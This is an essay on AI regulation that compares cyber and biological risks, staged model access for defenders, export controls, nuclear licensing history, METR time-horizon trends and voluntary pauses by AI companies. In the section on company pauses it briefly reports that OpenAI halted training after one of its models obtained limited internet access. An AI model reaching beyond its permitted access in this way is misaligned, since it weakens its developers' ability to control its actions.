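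The value of a head start depends on the repairs people make during it. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and maintainers can fix ten a day. After a 60-day head start, 400 flaws will remain unfixed when attackers get the model. Maintainers could fix them all in time with a 100-day head start, or in 60 days if someone paid for enough staff to fix 17 a day. But if half of users never install the repairs, many systems will remain open to attack either way.

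Money for maintainers may therefore matter as much as early access. In May 2026, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security team funded by a grant for open-source software. Even so, Whittaker writes that bug reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same. A regulator could require AI developers whose models find thousands of flaws to help pay for the fixes.

A longer head start also gives attackers more time to catch up. If 20 hostile groups each have a 1% chance a week of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one finds it within ten weeks is 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance a week, it is 18%. These chances will rise as attackers get better models, so the best head start will probably get shorter. Another company may also release an equivalent model before the head start ends.

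Somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. Large companies are easy to check, but hospitals, small towns and volunteer programmers also run or maintain software that attackers want to break into. Giving more partners access to the model gets more of this software fixed but makes a leak more likely. A sensible compromise is to give the model to a small group and pass its findings to everyone responsible for the affected software.

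Staged access would help less in biology. The first widely authorised Covid-19 vaccines came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and vaccinating most people took longer. A 60-day head start would be too short to develop a vaccine, especially for a pathogen that does not exist yet. It could be enough to update DNA screening, so the companies that write screening software should be among the first to test a new design model.

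### Export controls that hit the wrong people

Strict rules can weaken defence if they restrict a technique that attackers and defenders both use. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to control exports of tools for "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls defined intrusion software by what it does, such as avoiding detection and extracting data. That definition covered both spyware and the code that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. The controls also covered technology for developing such software, so a researcher who explained a flaw to a foreign manufacturer might have needed an export licence. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security companies objected that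 they would need thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal complications.

Meanwhile Italy licensed Hacking Team, one of the spyware companies that had prompted the controls, to export to dozens of countries, and did not revoke the licence until 2016. The members changed the wording in 2017 to exempt reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rules took effect only in 2022.

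An AI rule that banned models from writing working attack code would repeat the mistake. Calif's working attack persuaded the PHP team to act on a flaw it had known about for two years. It would be better to regulate who can use the ability and what they do with it. For example, a company could let a verified maintainer attack a copy of their own software but stop the same model from attacking someone else's server.

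### Where to be strict and where to be fast

More capable models will help both cyber attackers and defenders, and which side gains more depends largely on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose attackers exploit 1,400 flaws a year and each stays open for 30 days, which makes 42,000 days of exposure. A new model lets attackers exploit 20% more flaws but helps defenders fix them in 20 days. Exposure falls to 33,600 days, so the release makes people safer. If defenders only cut the time to 27 days, exposure rises to about 45,000 days and the release does harm. Officials can measure the number of exploited flaws and the time to fix them within months, and tell a company to restrict its model if exposure has risen.

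For most cyber abilities, then, regulators should prioritize early access for defenders, rapid repair of vulnerabilities and monitoring over withholding a model for years. A long delay would also leave defenders without the model, possibly while attackers used a rival one.

Defenders can't catch up in the same way with a contagious pathogen. If nothing slows it, an outbreak that starts with 100 people and doubles every week reaches about 100,000 in ten weeks and 100 million in 20. A vaccine developed in half the time Covid vaccines took would still arrive after those 20 weeks. Quarantine and masks could slow the outbreak, but neither depends much on AI. And because attacks are rare, a regulator could wait decades without learning whether a model had made them more likely.

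It therefore makes sense to demand strong evidence before releasing a model that might help people make a pathogen. The forecasters' figures allow a rough estimate of what this could be worth. If AI raised the yearly chance of a major outbreak costing $1 trillion from 0.3% to 0.7%, the expected loss would rise by $4 billion a year. But $1 trillion was the smallest loss that counted. If losses above it followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, the average loss would be 11 times as large, and the expected loss would rise by $44 billion a year. Barriers that cost a few billion dollars a year could then be worthwhile even if they removed only part of the danger.

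The two domains also need different baselines for marginal risk. In cyber, regulators can reasonably compare a new model with the tools attackers already have, because defenders have been using the same tools to fix vulnerabilities. In biology, that comparison can hide a growing danger. If each of ten models makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, the last makes success about 2.6 times as likely as it was at the start. Vaccines and hospitals will not have improved to match. Regulators should keep comparing biological help with what a person could do using the internet alone, as Hong and colleagues did.

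If an equivalent model is already available to download, restricting a new one won't remove the existing risk. That is a reason to spend more on screening and vaccines, and to be stricter with the next model that would add to that risk.

One model often has both biological and cyber abilities. If it runs on the company's own computers, regulators can still partly separate them, allowing the cyber abilities out quickly while holding back the biological ones. For example, the company can offer coding help to everyone and restrict detailed virology to verified researchers. An open-weight model can't be divided this way, so it should have to meet the stricter biological standard before release.

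### Attacks that cannot be patched

Some cyberattacks spread like epidemics. In May 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and led British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited, but writing patches quickly is not enough when many users don't install them.

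Attacks on infrastructure could be worse because many systems share the same equipment and fail together. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. If attackers instead destroyed large transformers across a region, restoring power would require replacements, which can take more than a year to build, and people would die in hospitals and unheated homes in the meantime.

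Rushed fixes can also make many systems fail at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Companies should therefore test updates on a few machines first, even though this gives attackers a little more time. For an urgent flaw, the test might last an hour rather than a week.

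These cases are a good reason to classify harms by whether they can spread before anyone stops them and whether anyone can repair the damage, rather than simply as "cyber" or "biological". If a model can reliably help people damage power stations, water systems or other equipment that takes months to replace, a regulator should apply the strict barriers it would use for pathogens. A model that helps people produce a toxin that cannot spread from person to person may need less caution than one that helps with a contagious virus.

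### The cost to vaccine research

Strict barriers in biology could also lead to deaths. The American Society for Microbiology has warned that the new limits on pathogen research could hinder the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News. Other specialists raised similar concerns in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The government responds that its policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and other essential medical products. That assurance may not help a scientist who cannot tell in advance whether an experiment would produce a more dangerous strain.

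Strict rules could lead to many deaths by delaying vaccines. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines had prevented about 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 1.2 million a month on average. If a comparable pandemic happened once in 50 years and strict rules delayed its vaccine by a month, the delay would lead to an average of 24,000 more deaths a year.

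On the other side, suppose the rules keep the yearly chance of a human-caused outbreak from rising from 0.3% to 0.7%. They would save an average of 4,000 lives a year if the outbreak would kill a million people, which is fewer than the delay loses, and 40,000 if it would kill ten million, which is more. The lives saved and lost are equal at six million deaths, and nobody can show whether the worst outbreak would kill more or fewer people than that.

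A regulator does not have to settle this if it can keep the barriers and avoid most of the delay. Few vaccine researchers need an AI model's help to make a virus spread more easily, and those who do can apply for access and work under supervision. Most need help with ordinary tasks, such as analysing data and planning trials, and that help can stay open to everyone. Cutting the delay from a month to a day would reduce the expected deaths from it from 24,000 a year to about 800, so a fast, well-staffed office for approving researchers could do as much for public health as a looser rule.

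## Tightening and loosening the rules over time

An approval office can work quickly and still enforce an outdated rule, because models and the defences against them keep changing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can redirect it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time people know, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, when few engines needed it. Some doctors objected, but nobody had measured the harm to children. American regulators began phasing it out in the 1970s and took more than 20 years to finish, partly because older cars relied on it.

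Several legal tools can make the dilemma less severe:

| Tool | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | A duty starts when tests find a named ability | The tests miss the ability |
| Expiry date | A rule ends unless lawmakers renew it | Lawmakers renew it out of habit, or let it lapse because they can't agree |
| Trial permission | A company operates on a small scale while officials watch | The trial is too small to reveal the harm |
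| Scheduled review | Officials reconsider the rule on a fixed date | Nobody acts on the review |
| Emergency power | An official tightens the rule at once | The measure outlives the emergency |

A capability trigger, which tightens the rules once AI gains a specified dangerous ability, suits AI best. Lawmakers can agree on it before they know when the ability will appear, and it costs companies little if the ability never does.

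Expiry dates are less reliable. Congress meant its support for terrorism insurance to last three years from 2002, but has extended it four times. By contrast, its 1994 ban on some semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. If a rule protects people from a harm with no agreed limit, a deadlocked legislature should not be able to end the rule by doing nothing. Expiry dates make more sense for permissions, because people stay protected when a permission lapses.

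Emergency measures do not always last. The export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's best models off the market for only twenty days, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*. But the economic historian Robert Higgs argued in 1987 that the American government grew in each crisis and never shrank all the way back.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

People who oppose strict AI rules often cite nuclear power as an industry that regulators ruined and could not revive. American reactors did become much more expensive. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus calculated in 2016 that the last reactors finished before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident cost roughly $1,800 to $2,500 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Those finished afterwards cost up to about $11,000. These figures exclude interest, which critics of the study considered a serious omission.

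The accident cannot explain all of this, because costs were already rising. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff found that the real cost of building a nuclear plant rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for a coal plant. Growth in electricity demand had also fallen from about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis to under 3%, and utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before 1979.

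Regulation contributed. After the accident the NRC required new equipment, training and emergency plans, and some owners had to rebuild parts of half-finished plants. But the effect of the rules is hard to separate from that of interest rates. Suppose a utility has borrowed $2 billion and new rules delay its plant by four years. The delay adds about $0.4 billion to the debt at 5% interest, and about $1.1 billion at 12%, a plausible rate around 1980. The new rules and the higher interest rate together caused the extra $0.7 billion.

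A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues attributed 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering and supervising workers. Some of that increase came from safety rules and some from poor management. South Korea also regulated its reactors, but its reported construction costs fell, probably because it kept building similar designs. Regulation therefore seems to have raised costs a lot in the United States, and more so because rules changed during construction, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause.

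### The deaths from other fuels

Stopping a reactor is safer only if its replacement kills fewer people. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. Gas caused about 3 and nuclear power less than 0.1. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would kill roughly 200 people a year, and replacing it with gas would kill a little over 20.

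Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that Germany's decision to close its reactors had led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal plants ran more. The figure is a statistical estimate, and it would be lower with cleaner coal plants or more wind power. Still, these deaths are a harm caused by strictness, and a regulator who looks only at reactors will not count them.

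For AI, the replacement is usually last year's model or a person doing the same work. If a hospital has to wait two months for a better diagnostic system, it loses the new system's improvement over the old one for those two months. Patients may die as a result, but the loss is unlikely to be as large as the difference between a reactor and a coal plant.

### The nuclear reforms of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite many of its rules and generally set an 18-month limit for deciding on each new reactor application. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that followed in July 2026.

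In October the NRC finished its first major change under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Companies applying for a commercial licence can now use data from reactors that the Energy and War Departments have tested. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain any difference in design or site that could affect safety. A second October rule is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year, Newsroom America reports. In November the agency narrowed the work of its independent advisory committee to important safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

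Radiation is the most disputed part. The order told the NRC to adopt "science-based radiation limits". For 50 years, operators have had to keep doses below a maximum and also "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that in July the NRC proposed dropping ALARA while keeping the maximum doses. Operators would instead take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this removed ambiguity without lowering the standard.

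ALARA rests on a model in which any extra radiation adds a proportional risk of cancer. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that researchers struggle to test this at low doses because they cannot easily tell which cancers radiation caused. If a worker's yearly dose rose from 0.1 rem to 1 rem, still well below the American limit of 5, the fatal cancer risk added by each year at work would rise from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000, on the usual assumption of a 5% risk per 100 rem. If such doses are harmless, there would be no added risk. The reform does not resolve whether low doses are harmful, and rising demand for electricity seems to have prompted it more than any new evidence about cancer.

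Governments can therefore loosen even very strict rules fairly quickly, but rebuilding the industry takes much longer. The NRC authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, and by then many experienced builders and suppliers had gone. The two reactors it approved in 2012 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. An AI company that waits three months keeps its engineers and computers, so a short delay should do much less lasting damage than the nuclear comparison implies, though a ten-year ban might do more.

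### Five doublings before a law takes effect

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that the time horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, time horizons would double five times, growing about 32-fold, during an 18-month wait before a law takes effect, like the one for most of the SAFE AI Act.

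The factor depends heavily on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the doubling time would still change the factor from 32 to 23 or 47. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, which would make the factor only 6.

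A time horizon is also easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result a computer can check. The human times used to measure difficulty come from skilled people who are new to the task, so someone who knows the project would often be faster. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

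Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is too large to ignore, although it would be exaggerated if some of the companies' tasks were impossible, as they may have been.

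Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon 32 times as long also does not make a model 32 times as dangerous.

The trend is still useful for judging whether models will gain a particular ability before a law takes effect. Suppose breaking into a certain kind of network takes an expert 20 hours, and models can now do similar tasks that take an expert up to 2 hours. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about 12 months. If the trend holds for hacking, a law with an 18-month wait would take effect about six months too late.

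Lawmakers can shorten the wait by giving a regulator basic powers at once and leaving the detailed standards for later. They can also let officials change numerical thresholds. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold itself, whereas the California agency that reviews SB 53's definitions each year can only recommend changes to the legislature. Even a yearly review is slow when time horizons grow tenfold between reviews. But an agency that can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it quickly too. The ALARA proposal is a reason to require officials to publish their evidence for either change.

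### Pauses that companies chose themselves

Companies can change their own rules faster than legislatures can change laws, and they have both tightened and loosened them. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision critics cited in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone achieves little if less careful competitors carry on.

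On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October, it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after one of them got limited access to the internet. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the company used the September pause to strengthen its safeguards.

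On 30 November Anthropic moved back towards caution. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

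Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think the six-week delay will do little to slow AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, which he considers slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

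Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its successors. Forecasters have modelled that idea too, along with a limit on the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable:

| Measure | Source | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
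| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | Lifland | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities | Larsen and Dean | About a year for an "intelligence explosion" |

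Gould and Bostock explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that researchers would keep using the previous model during the waiting period, and that it is only slightly worse. The estimate for a cap comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so their agreement does not independently confirm them. They also depend on the assumption that AI will soon take over much of AI research, which Naam's data gives some reason to doubt.

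Anthropic's six weeks could be worthwhile if they produce better protection against theft, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day as they would have otherwise. Delaying those capabilities was not the main purpose. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether protection has improved, so the company should publish what it improved.

The main disagreement is over how long a slowdown needs to be. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and that any adequate slowdown therefore needs an international agreement. Neither Amodei nor Lifland can prove how long the safety research will take.

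Some employees of AI companies want governments to prepare for a slowdown before anyone agrees on how long it should last. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed for one. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The pauses of 2026 suggest that a company can still stop for a few weeks. But each company chose when to restart, and a commitment that a company can drop at any time gives the public little protection.

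### Lost benefits

Delaying a model withholds its benefits as well as its dangers, and a ban in Italy gives a small measure of the lost benefits. In 2023 the country's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. People adapted partly by evading the block, as use of tools for getting around it rose at the same time.

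Regulators can reduce the loss by restricting only the dangerous use. Amodei's waiting period would stop a company from using a new model to develop the next one, but customers could use the new model in the meantime. Lorica doubts a related proposal to require three to nine months of public use first, because the public would not test the model with a laboratory's own research tools.

### Advantages for large companies

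Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If safety rules cost each company $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Large companies may also help write the rules. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the White House previewed its framework for reviewing models with selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations asked for the framework to be published.

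Privacy law offers some evidence of how large this effect can be. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside suppliers of services such as advertising and analytics, and the market for those services became about 17% more concentrated. However, the law covered businesses of nearly every size, while most frontier AI rules exempt small developers.

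Trial permissions can help newcomers. A study by the Bank for International Settlements found that young firms that joined the British financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, perhaps because investors trusted the regulator's scrutiny. The secret American framework hinders newcomers, and publishing it would help small developers without making the review less strict.

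### Movement to other countries and open models

Companies might also move to countries with laxer rules, though studies of environmental law suggest that this effect is usually small. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed these studies in 2017 and found that strict rules had little influence on where firms put their factories, compared with transport costs, wages and nearness to customers. Code is easier to move than a factory, but AI developers also need chips, electricity and specialists. Moving also wouldn't exempt them from the EU's rules, which apply to anyone who sells a model in the EU.

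A developer can avoid such rules by leaving the market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. This denied European customers access without making the models safer for anyone else.

Users can get around a rule more easily than companies can, by downloading an open-weight model or using a foreign service. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a rule holds back an American model for a year and an equivalent foreign model arrives after nine months, the rule provides at most nine months of protection, and for the last three months it mostly keeps the model from people who obey the rule.

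A regulator could therefore set triggers for loosening as well as tightening. A cyber restriction might end once software makers have repaired the flaws that a model can find, or once anyone can download an equivalent model. For biological abilities, ending the restriction because an equivalent is available would be too lenient, since each release would then justify the next. Those restrictions should last until a defence such as compulsory DNA screening is working, even if some users switch to other models in the meantime.
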